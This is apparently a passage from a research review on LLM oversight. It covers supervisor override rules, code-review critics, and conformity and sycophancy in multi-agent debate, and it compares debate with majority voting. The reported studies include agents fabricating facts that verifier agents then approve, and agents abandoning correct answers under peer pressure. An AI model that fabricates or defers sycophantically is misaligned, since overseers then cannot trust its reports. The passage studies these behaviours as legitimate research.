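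Studies differ on whether finding errors or fixing them is harder. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which covers both debate and self-review, an agent that noticed an error usually replaced it with another wrong answer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions on average and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so failures were common at both steps.

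Repair was much easier in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), where a verifier compared a model's claims with reference data. The model fixed 80–97% of the errors that the verifier flagged, and the main remaining problem was errors that the verifier missed. Repair was probably easier because the verifier supplied the correct value from a database. When another detection method only signalled that a claim was unreliable, 46% of the regenerated claims were correct. For the same reason, a supervisor that sends back the path "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" gives the worker more useful information than one that says the function looks unsafe.

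### Free override and required evidence

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measures what happens when a supervisor must prove its case before replacing an answer. Each task has seven options and two duties in order of priority. In the 96 policy tasks, the chosen policy must be acceptable to one protected party and, among the acceptable policies, should be the best for everyone overall. In the 96 portfolio tasks, the chosen set of public projects must stay within budget and reach enough of a protected group, and among the sets that do, it should bring the most public benefit.

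For every task, the supervisor reviewed three proposals: the best option, one that broke the first duty, and one that satisfied the first duty but wasn't the best. The supervisors were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ali applied two rules to the same set of reviews. Under free override, any readable recommendation becomes the final answer. Under the evidence rule, a recommendation takes effect only if the supervisor correctly documents that the proposal breaks the first duty and that the recommended replacement doesn't. A program checks this documentation against the task data.

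| Tasks and supervisor | Correct proposals spoiled under free override (of 96) | Acceptable proposals improved to the best option under free override (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policy, Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The evidence rule would have zeros in both columns because it forbids any change to a proposal that satisfies the first duty. In the experiment's policy tasks, this restriction prevented a great deal of damage with little downside, but in the portfolio tasks it also blocked many useful improvements. For proposals that did break the first duty, the two rules reached the best option almost equally often.

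The break-even formula explains the difference. For proposals that satisfy the first duty, the evidence rule is equivalent to no review, so free override helps only if the share of proposals that are already the best is below the break-even share. On portfolios, the break-even share is 46% for Qwen (*r* = 0.51, *f* = 0.59) and 68% for Mistral. On the policy tasks, the break-even shares are only 2% and 7%, so free override would help only if the worker almost never found the best policy.

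When the same models made their own policy proposals as workers, Qwen chose the best policy in only 8 of 96 tasks and Mistral in only 4. Letting the supervisor override these choices freely then corrected two of Qwen's answers but made seven right ones wrong. For Mistral, it corrected six and made four right ones wrong.

The figure of 85 out of 96 isn't good evidence of how supervisors typically behave, because these two could barely do the policy tasks. Across all three kinds of proposal, free override ended on the best policy in fewer than one case in ten. In an easier version with only one acceptable policy, free override spoiled eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral.

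The prompt might also have encouraged changes because it always asked for a recommendation, even though the supervisor could recommend the original proposal. Ali therefore ran another test, on 48 of the policy tasks, in which the supervisor had to choose explicitly whether to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 that it could have improved, and it made only 27 of the 48 rule-breaking proposals acceptable. Mistral, by contrast, replaced every correct proposal with a worse one. It also found the best policy in 30 of the 48 cases where the proposal was merely acceptable, introduced five new violations, and made 47 of the 48 rule-breaking proposals acceptable.

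Neither model escalated. This is weak evidence about whether they would ask for help when they need it, because the instructions reserved escalation for cases the supervisor couldn't verify, and every task contained the information needed to verify it.

Both models were also compressed to run on a single computer, and the tasks had exact answers. Much of agents' work involves no duty that a program can check so completely. Even when it does, an evidence rule enforces the duty as the builder wrote it, including any mistakes.

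### Misses and false alarms in code review

Code review gives the clearest measurements of how often critics go wrong. The relevant measures are recall, the share of real problems that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its complaints that are correct. Low recall limits how much a supervisor can repair, and low precision raises the risk of corrupting correct work.

In early work at OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs so that they would know which errors CriticGPT should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial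 complaints than the contractors did.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. A search procedure let the researchers choose longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which balance was best. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT made fewer spurious complaints than it did alone, though more than contractors working without it. The code samples were short, and the critic couldn't explore a whole project.

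Later reviewers can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that giving GPT-5 access to the full codebase and letting it run code increased the number of critical issues it caught and reduced false alarms. They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, on the grounds that engineers will bypass a noisy reviewer. Their rule is to maximise

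P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing a bug would waste an hour later, the comment is worth making when the reviewer is more than 21% sure the bug is real. If missing it would waste only 6 minutes, the reviewer needs to be about 94% sure. These figures are invented, but they show why a sensible reviewer would report a possible security hole but not a possible typo.

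OpenAI reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and that authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, so these percentages don't measure precision. They also don't count the bugs that the reviewer missed.

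Independent benchmarks give a less favourable picture:

- *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that low precision was the main weakness of the tools it tested. Some combinations of tool and model made more than seven false alarms per pull request (a proposed set of changes to a codebase).
- *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested reviewers including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review, which found about 40% of the issues in a benchmark based on human reviewers' comments.
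- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, used 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source Python project. The best agents found about a third of the bugs.

The last of these also measures the usefulness of comments separately from bug detection. Judges rated 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that evaluated it by reading its comments could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches. Reviewers based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did better on serious bugs, finding nearly half of the high-severity ones when they criticised and revised their own reviews.

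These recall figures aren't directly comparable with one another or with CriticGPT's, because the bugs and the amount of code differ. The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues also counts only one known bug in each pull request, so finding a different real bug doesn't raise a reviewer's detection score. It uses language models to judge the comments. Stronger reviewers than GPT-5.2 may find more bugs. Still, Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide alone whether code is merged.

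A supervisor can also miss an error because it looks in the wrong place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identified 44 runs in which a verifying agent approved something it shouldn't have. The trouble began with a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, information garbled between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a faulty brief in 2. The verifying agent would have had to check where a fact came from to catch a fabrication, and compare the assignment with the user's original request to catch a faulty brief. In the file example, if the supervisor had left the "/safedir" restriction out of the assignment, the worker's function could have met every stated criterion and still opened the wrong files.

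## Do agents in a debate change their answers for good reasons?

A debate can improve on its agents' first answers only if some agents change them. The best reason to change an answer is an argument that exposes a mistake. But an agent may also change its answer because its peers outnumber it, because it was prompted to reconsider, or by chance.

Between one round of debate and the next, an agent's answer can change from wrong to right, change from right to wrong, stay right, or stay wrong. An agent that stays wrong may keep the same wrong answer or switch to a different one.

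Repairs and corruptions cancel out in the accuracy figure, so a debate that produces a hundred of each appears to have had no effect. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this result. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under separate conditions, including once alone and once after reading the other agents' answers and reasoning. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of the questions in both cases. The table compares the two votes question by question. Its two larger figures are calculated from the reported accuracy.

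| | Right after reading peers | Wrong after reading peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right after reconsidering alone | 3,683 | 107 |
| Wrong after reconsidering alone | 107 | 1,003 |

The team's result differed on 214 questions, though some of those differences are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the team had kept its corrections without changing any right answers to wrong ones, it would have gained about two points.

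### Changes with and without an argument

Agents often change their answers even without input from peers. On the questions where the GPT-4o agents disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when reconsidering alone, 47% after seeing their peers' answers, and 51% after also seeing the reasoning. The rate for reconsidering alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on the wording of the request. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

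To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of them, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without any reasoning. In another 487, the agent kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers but switched after reading their reasoning.

| What the agent saw when it switched | Repairs | Corruptions | One wrong answer to another |
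|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers only | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The 960 agents in the top row had no arguments to read, so they can't have been persuaded by one. The agents in the bottom row may have been, but their changes included slightly more corruptions than repairs.

Another experiment tested how much the quality of the argument matters. Each model received a correct answer as its own previous answer, and a message from one peer with a wrong answer. The wrong answer stayed the same while its presentation varied. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

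| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Hao and colleagues chose these 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so its high rates don't describe ordinary debates or show that it is generally easier to mislead than the other two models. The differences within each column are more informative. Text that only resembled an argument made GPT-4o change its answer more often, but not the other two models. All three changed their answers most often in response to reasoning about the actual question, so they did respond to content, but they didn't reliably detect that the reasoning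 was wrong. The messages with reasoning were also longer, which may explain part of the effect.

### Agents that yield too easily

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had teams of three agents debate common-sense questions, exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics for two rounds. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small or old models. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Accuracy on the common-sense questions fell in all ten teams, by between 0.8 and 8 points, although the smallest drops are within the margin of error. In mathematics, six of the ten teams improved.

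Combining models of different strength had mixed effects. The table compares debates among three copies of Llama with debates where a weaker or stronger model replaces one copy. Each cell gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate, in percent.

| Team | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral (weaker) | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
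| Two Llama, one GPT-4o-mini (stronger) | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

The loss from debating roughly doubled when the team had a weaker member, while a team with a stronger one gained from debating on two of the three tasks. Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can hurt even when strong models are in the majority, but the evidence for this is weaker, since two copies of GPT-4o-mini debating with one Mistral lost only 0.4 to 2.2 points.

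Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This can be rational, because if several equally capable peers agree on a different answer, that is some evidence that the lone agent is wrong. The question is whether agents give their peers' agreement more weight than it deserves.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found a neat way to test this. They had copies of the same model debate, with each agent seeing only one peer. When two copies disagree, neither is more likely to be right on average, so an agent that judged only the content should adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. They call the rate of adopting the peer's answer conformity (*C*) and the rate of keeping its own obstinacy (*O*), and they model the gap as

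*C* − *O* = [(*bₚ* − *bₛ*) + (*wₚ* − *wₛ*)] / *B*

Here *bₚ* and *bₛ* are the agent's prior beliefs in the peer's answer and in its own, *wₚ* and *wₛ* are the extra weights it gives an answer for being labelled as the peer's or its own, and *B* is the sum of its belief weights after the update. If the agents are identical, the first bracket averages to zero over many questions, so a persistent gap must come from the labels.

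The difference between the rates at which agents adopted a peer's answer and kept their own was often large. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels in the prompt showing which answer was whose, the figures were 51% and 49%. Across five open models and four tasks, these labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 model-task combinations.

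This tendency to agree too readily is called sycophancy, and researchers first studied it in models that flatter their users. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, examined it in debates using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, which are larger than most models in these experiments. They took debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and measured how often at least one agent was wrong at the end. For two copies of Llama on common-sense questions, this happened 86% of the time. The figure includes debates in which the agents kept disagreeing, so it overstates how often the right agent gave in.

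Yao and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-mini, score each agent from 0 to 100 on how much it echoed others without reasoning independently. Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5-mini was told to count changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy, so the two measures overlap. The scores rose in later rounds, and Yao and colleagues recommend stopping debates after two or three.

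### Is it easier to mislead an agent than to correct it?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested both how often peers mislead a model and how often they correct it. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. The peers gave no reasons, only messages such as "I go with (B)". They were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or split. The table shows the percentage of right answers that the models abandoned and the percentage of wrong answers that they corrected.

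| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers → all wrong | Wrong answers repaired: split peers → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 |
| Combined | 15.6 → 62.9 | 32.7 → 51.5 |

Wrong peers raised corruption by 47 points, while right peers raised repair by only 19. Part of this difference comes from the baseline, a split condition in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave three different wrong ones. The right answer was therefore already the most common, which left less for unanimously right peers to add. The gap in final rates is much smaller, with unanimously wrong peers overturning 63% of right answers and unanimously right peers repairing 52% of wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B there is practically no gap, because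 it followed the group almost every time.

The remaining gap may partly reflect difficulty, since the questions a model first got wrong are likely to be harder. On those questions, models switched to their peers' answer 57% of the time when the peers all agreed on a different wrong answer, and 52% of the time when they all agreed on the right one. These models seem to follow a unanimous group at about the same rate whether it is right or wrong. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change an agent's accuracy, but it can turn scattered mistakes into a majority.

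Hao and colleagues found the opposite imbalance when a right answer was available. Among agents with similar numbers of peers on their side, those that started out wrong adopted a right peer's answer 33% of the time, while those that started out right adopted a wrong peer's answer 24% of the time. The bigger obstacle was that often no peer had the right answer. This was true for 49% of the agents that started out wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone.

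### Agents that hardly move

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports that agents rarely changed their answers, even when they argued. Committees of two or three agents debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some committees had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some had three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each agent first answered alone. On each later turn, it replied to a peer, rated its agreement with that peer and restated its own answer.

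Each turn came with an instruction that set its tone. When friendly instructions asked agents to seek common ground, they reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies, depending on the committee. When hostile instructions asked them to stress-test each position, they reported it in only 9.5–19.3%. A judge model that read the replies without seeing these ratings mostly agreed with them. Yet the agents kept their initial option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons between their first and last answers.

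The arguments had some effect on the reasons behind those answers. In one debate about university education, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but challenged two of its reasons. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote part of its position without changing its answer. In another case an agent did change its answer after a peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which looks like a good reason.

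Without correct answers to compare against, Qian can't count how often agents fixed wrong answers or abandoned right ones, or tell whether an agent that kept its answer was stubborn or sensible. The experiment shows that the amount of agreement agents express can change a lot while their answers stay the same. The tone of a transcript is therefore poor evidence that agreeing agents were persuaded or that agents in a heated debate tested the team's answer.

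### Why the results differ

Choi and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas Qian's overall figures include every turn. Even without a tone instruction, most replies reported strong agreement, so many agents probably had little reason to change their answers. Qian's counts for two-member debates allow a fairer comparison. After a peer had disagreed with them, agents reached a different conclusion about 22% of the time in committees of identical models, 18% in committees from one family and 11% in mixed ones. These rates are well above the 4–5% of all turns on which agents switched options, but far below the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, which almost always gave up its answer.

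The amount of pressure also differs. Qu and colleagues exposed a model to six unanimous peers, while an agent in a two-member committee faced only one. The task matters too, because an argument can reveal an arithmetic error more conclusively than a flaw in an opinion. Finally, models respond differently to the same pressure. With six wrong peers, Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B 96%.

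Qian's agents all reasoned before replying, which probably helps to explain why they were steadier. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) exposed 12 open models to seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials when they answered immediately, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. But none of these experiments tested the same recent models on both factual and opinion questions under one protocol, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from the task.

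### Do the proposed remedies work?

Hiding agents' identities by removing the labels "self" and "peer" has the most encouraging results. When Choi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, wrong peers corrupted right answers 64.3% less often, while right peers repaired wrong answers only 14.9% less often. In most other combinations of model and task, corruption also fell by a larger percentage than repair.

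Other labels can sway agents for equally poor reasons. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to "Group Blue", it adopted a wrong answer from a blue majority in 16.4% of trials and from a green majority in 4.2%. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, titles such as "team leader" made models more likely to adopt an answer, by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. Builders lose little by hiding such titles, unless the titles reflect a measured difference in reliability.

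**Private answers before discussion.** Kaesberg and colleagues found that having agents draft answers alone before discussion improved accuracy by a few points. Drafting alone can produce answers that might otherwise never appear, but agents may still abandon them during the discussion. In the studies by Hao and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues, the agents that gave way to their peers had all answered privately first.

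Committing to an answer may also make an agent less likely to change it. In Qian's debates, Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 46% when it saw only the question, and 93% when its own earlier answer was also in the context. This would help an agent whose first answer was right, but it would make a wrong answer harder to correct.

Assigning an agent to dissent has a precedent in Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s. Participants went along with an obviously wrong group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Language models don't seem to respond in the same way. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference to conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter didn't, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%.

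Dissent is even less useful when an agent is told to disagree regardless of what it would otherwise have answered. Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose its peer's conclusion. The peer's replies became much more critical, but the peer changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

Yao and colleagues used prompts to make each agent more or less agreeable, and found that the best teams often combined agreeable and argumentative agents. However, the mix mattered little for two copies of Qwen3-32B on common-sense questions. Their accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations, and was lowest when both were as agreeable as possible. Picking the best of 45 combinations after the fact also exaggerates the benefit of varied personalities.

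None of these experiments directly tests showing agents the arguments without the vote counts, but the size of the majority clearly influences agents. Hao and colleagues constructed groups of four peers and varied how many were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Hiding the count could protect a lone agent that is right, but it would also remove a useful signal when the majority is right. Deleting the tally would not be enough to hide the count, because an agent that reads every peer's argument can count the answers itself. The system would have to show one argument for each distinct answer.

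**Instructions to think independently.** Asking agents to be careful tends to prevent good changes as well as bad ones. In the debates of Wynn and colleagues, telling agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers didn't reduce corruption, and in many cases increased it. Qu and colleagues had models reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer. Corruption by unanimously wrong peers fell from 64% to 41%, but repair by unanimously right peers also fell, from 53% to 33%. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar drawback, possibly because a model that has written out a case for a wrong answer continues to rely on it.

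Hao and colleagues show why such prompts are hard to make work. They used the answer key to find agents that started out right, then prompted those most at risk of abandoning their answers to think independently. Corruption fell by 13.6 percentage points. Without the key, they gave the prompt to the fifth of all agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Corruption fell by 1.4 points and repair by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The prompt works when only agents that are already right receive it, but without an answer key, a system needs something like a verifier to identify them.

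## Does debate among peers improve accuracy more than a vote?

Every debate starts with separate answers, so a team could skip the discussion and take a majority vote. Debate is worth the extra computation only if it is more accurate than that vote. If both methods get the same amount of computation, debate has to beat a vote over more answers, because the computation used for discussion could generate additional answers instead.

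### The original claim

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy on tasks ranging from arithmetic to biographies. However, the majority vote they compared it with had a smaller budget.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can also depend on how a program extracts the final answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave school mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and extracted its final answers in two ways. One used the rules of Du and colleagues, and the other relied on an instruction to put the final answer in a fixed format. The table shows the percentage of answers scored as correct.

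| | Rules of Du and colleagues | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2 | 87.1 |
| Debate, two rounds | 75.3 | 88.7 |
| Majority vote | 67.0 | 94.0 |

Debate scores 8 points higher than the vote under the older rules and 5 points lower under the fixed format. The older rules apparently missed many correct answers, but missed fewer after a debate. Du and colleagues used a different model, so this comparison can't show how much of their result came from the same problem.

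Smit and colleagues challenged the claim in 2024. Choi and colleagues summarise that study as finding debate no better than advanced single-agent methods and sensitive to its settings. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 28 comparisons from it, in which the multi-agent systems on average matched a single answer and scored 2.1 points lower than methods that combine several attempts. Smit and colleagues didn't report matched budgets, so their study doesn't settle the question.

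The same pattern appears across the nine published studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit. In 318 comparisons that tested a team against both a single answer and several combined attempts, the team beat the single answer 123 times, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the combined attempts. Most of those 53 wins over a single answer were small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so we can't infer from these counts how often teams win in general.

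### Five answers, with and without a debate

Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven sets: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. One method took a vote on these first answers. The others held a debate before voting, so the plain vote always took less computation. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

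| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, all agents read one another, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, agents read only some peers, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| The same, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| A central agent merges the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| The same, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

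The vote had the highest average for both models. With Qwen, its whole lead over a two-round debate came from mathematics, where the vote scored 99% against 76% on arithmetic and 94% against 89% on school problems. On the other five sets, debate led by an average of 1.3 points with Qwen, while the vote led by 1.4 points with Llama. Each set had at most 300 questions, so these two small gaps could be chance.

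The gap between debate and voting in mathematics also closed with a larger model. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on school problems with a vote and 94.0% with a two-round debate. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within about a percentage point of a vote on all four datasets tested.

Other experiments let the vote use as many answers as the debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, each in a debate with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common sense. Compared with a vote among nine separate answers, debate had no advantage on the first two and scored 2.3 points lower on common sense. In ten teams that mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through the fifth, so the improvement seems to come from the first exchange.

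Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched debate and voting by tokens rather than by number of responses. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated 250 difficult exam questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right, using about 14,000. The uncertainty interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of debate, so debate may still have a small benefit. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust wrong answers more often after debate.

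The results are mixed. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate slightly beat voting on average, with many gains and losses on individual questions cancelling out. A system that could identify in advance which questions would benefit could debate only those. However, statistics from an initial vote could be used to identify questions where debate was safe, but not those where it was useful.

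### Why an exchange might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which agents treat one another's answers as votes. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the probability that it chooses a particular answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by one for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

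Suppose three identical agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2, so each has a 60% chance of being right. After all three answer, each agent reads the three answers and updates its two weights, which now add up to 8.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
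| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60%. Some debates move the agents towards the truth and others move them away, but the expected accuracy of an agent stays where it began. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If *pₜ* is an agent's chance of being right in round *t*, then

E[*pₜ₊₁* | everything up to round *t*] = *pₜ*

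A vote, by contrast, improves on the individual agents without any debate. At least two of the three agents are right 64.8% of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, this falls to 64.2%, because their second answers all depend on the same three first answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

A second theorem shows that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the team grows, provided that the right answer is the most likely one and the agents err independently. It promises little for teams of ordinary size. When each agent is right with probability *p* > ½, Choi and colleagues' lower bound for a majority of *N* agents is

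1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²)

With five independent agents, each correct with probability *p* = 0.6, this bound guarantees a majority vote only about 10% accuracy, although its exact accuracy is 68%. Real agents tend to share mistakes, which makes their vote less accurate.

### Do agents behave as the theorem assumes?

The martingale result depends heavily on the assumption that agents only count answers, so a right answer and a wrong one add the same weight, however good the reasoning behind them. An agent that could recognise the better argument would give right answers more weight, and its expected accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore shows that counting answers alone can't raise an agent's expected accuracy, but it doesn't rule out improvement from arguments.

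It also assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true when identical agents all read one another, but can be false in other networks. In an example from Choi and colleagues, three agents are arranged in a line, and each has a 50% chance of being right at first. If only the agent at one end answers correctly, the middle agent's belief in the right answer after one round is 40%, while the average across the three agents it reads is 38%. The middle agent's expected accuracy therefore falls slightly in the next round. The assumption can also be false when a team uses different models, although the team's combined belief may still be a martingale.

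To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the five agents during the debate, before any vote, and found mostly flat lines. But the plot starts after the first exchange. Adding the single-agent score as a starting point gives a different picture for Qwen2.5-7B (percent correct):

| Questions | One agent, no debate | Average agent, round 1 | Average agent, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
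| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Better chatbot reply | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

The theorem fits four or five of these sets well. But in arithmetic, the average agent lost 27 points in the first exchange, far too much for a process that leaves accuracy unchanged. Llama also lost 8 to 10 points on the two mathematics sets. Debate seems to have systematically lowered accuracy in these cases, which account for most of the vote's lead.

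If the problem is that right and wrong answers spread equally well, protecting right answers should help. Choi and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote without discussion. Real systems have no answer key, so the researchers also tried two substitutes. In one, an agent kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but the best average was 76.3%, slightly below the vote.

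### Revising alone

The extra rounds of a debate give agents a second chance at the question as well as their peers' opinions. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested these effects separately. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question and then revised their answers twice, either after reading the other nine agents' answers or after seeing only their own previous answer. Both versions ended with a vote. The questions were school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

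In the table, "lost" is the share of right answers that agents abandoned in the last round of debate, and "recovered" is the share of wrong answers that they corrected.

| Questions and model | Revising alone (%) | Debate (%) | Lost (%) | Recovered (%) | Tokens per question, alone → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 58.8 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 5,396 → 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 20.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 10,707 → 23,816 |
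| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 5,335 → 17,809 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7 | 60.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 6,170 → 17,401 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 65.3 | 62.0 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 12,831 → 28,631 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7 | 45.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 7,009 → 18,723 |

Debate scored lower in every row while using two to three times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents generated about 2,400 tokens per question with either method, but debate raised their input from 3,060 tokens to 15,812.

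Some of these differences are unreliable. Neither of the two for Llama is statistically significant. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard disappeared when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Debate then scored 61.7% and revising alone 60.0%. The debaters also received only extracts of their peers' reasoning, limited to 140 tokens each, which may have removed the arguments most likely to persuade them for good reasons.

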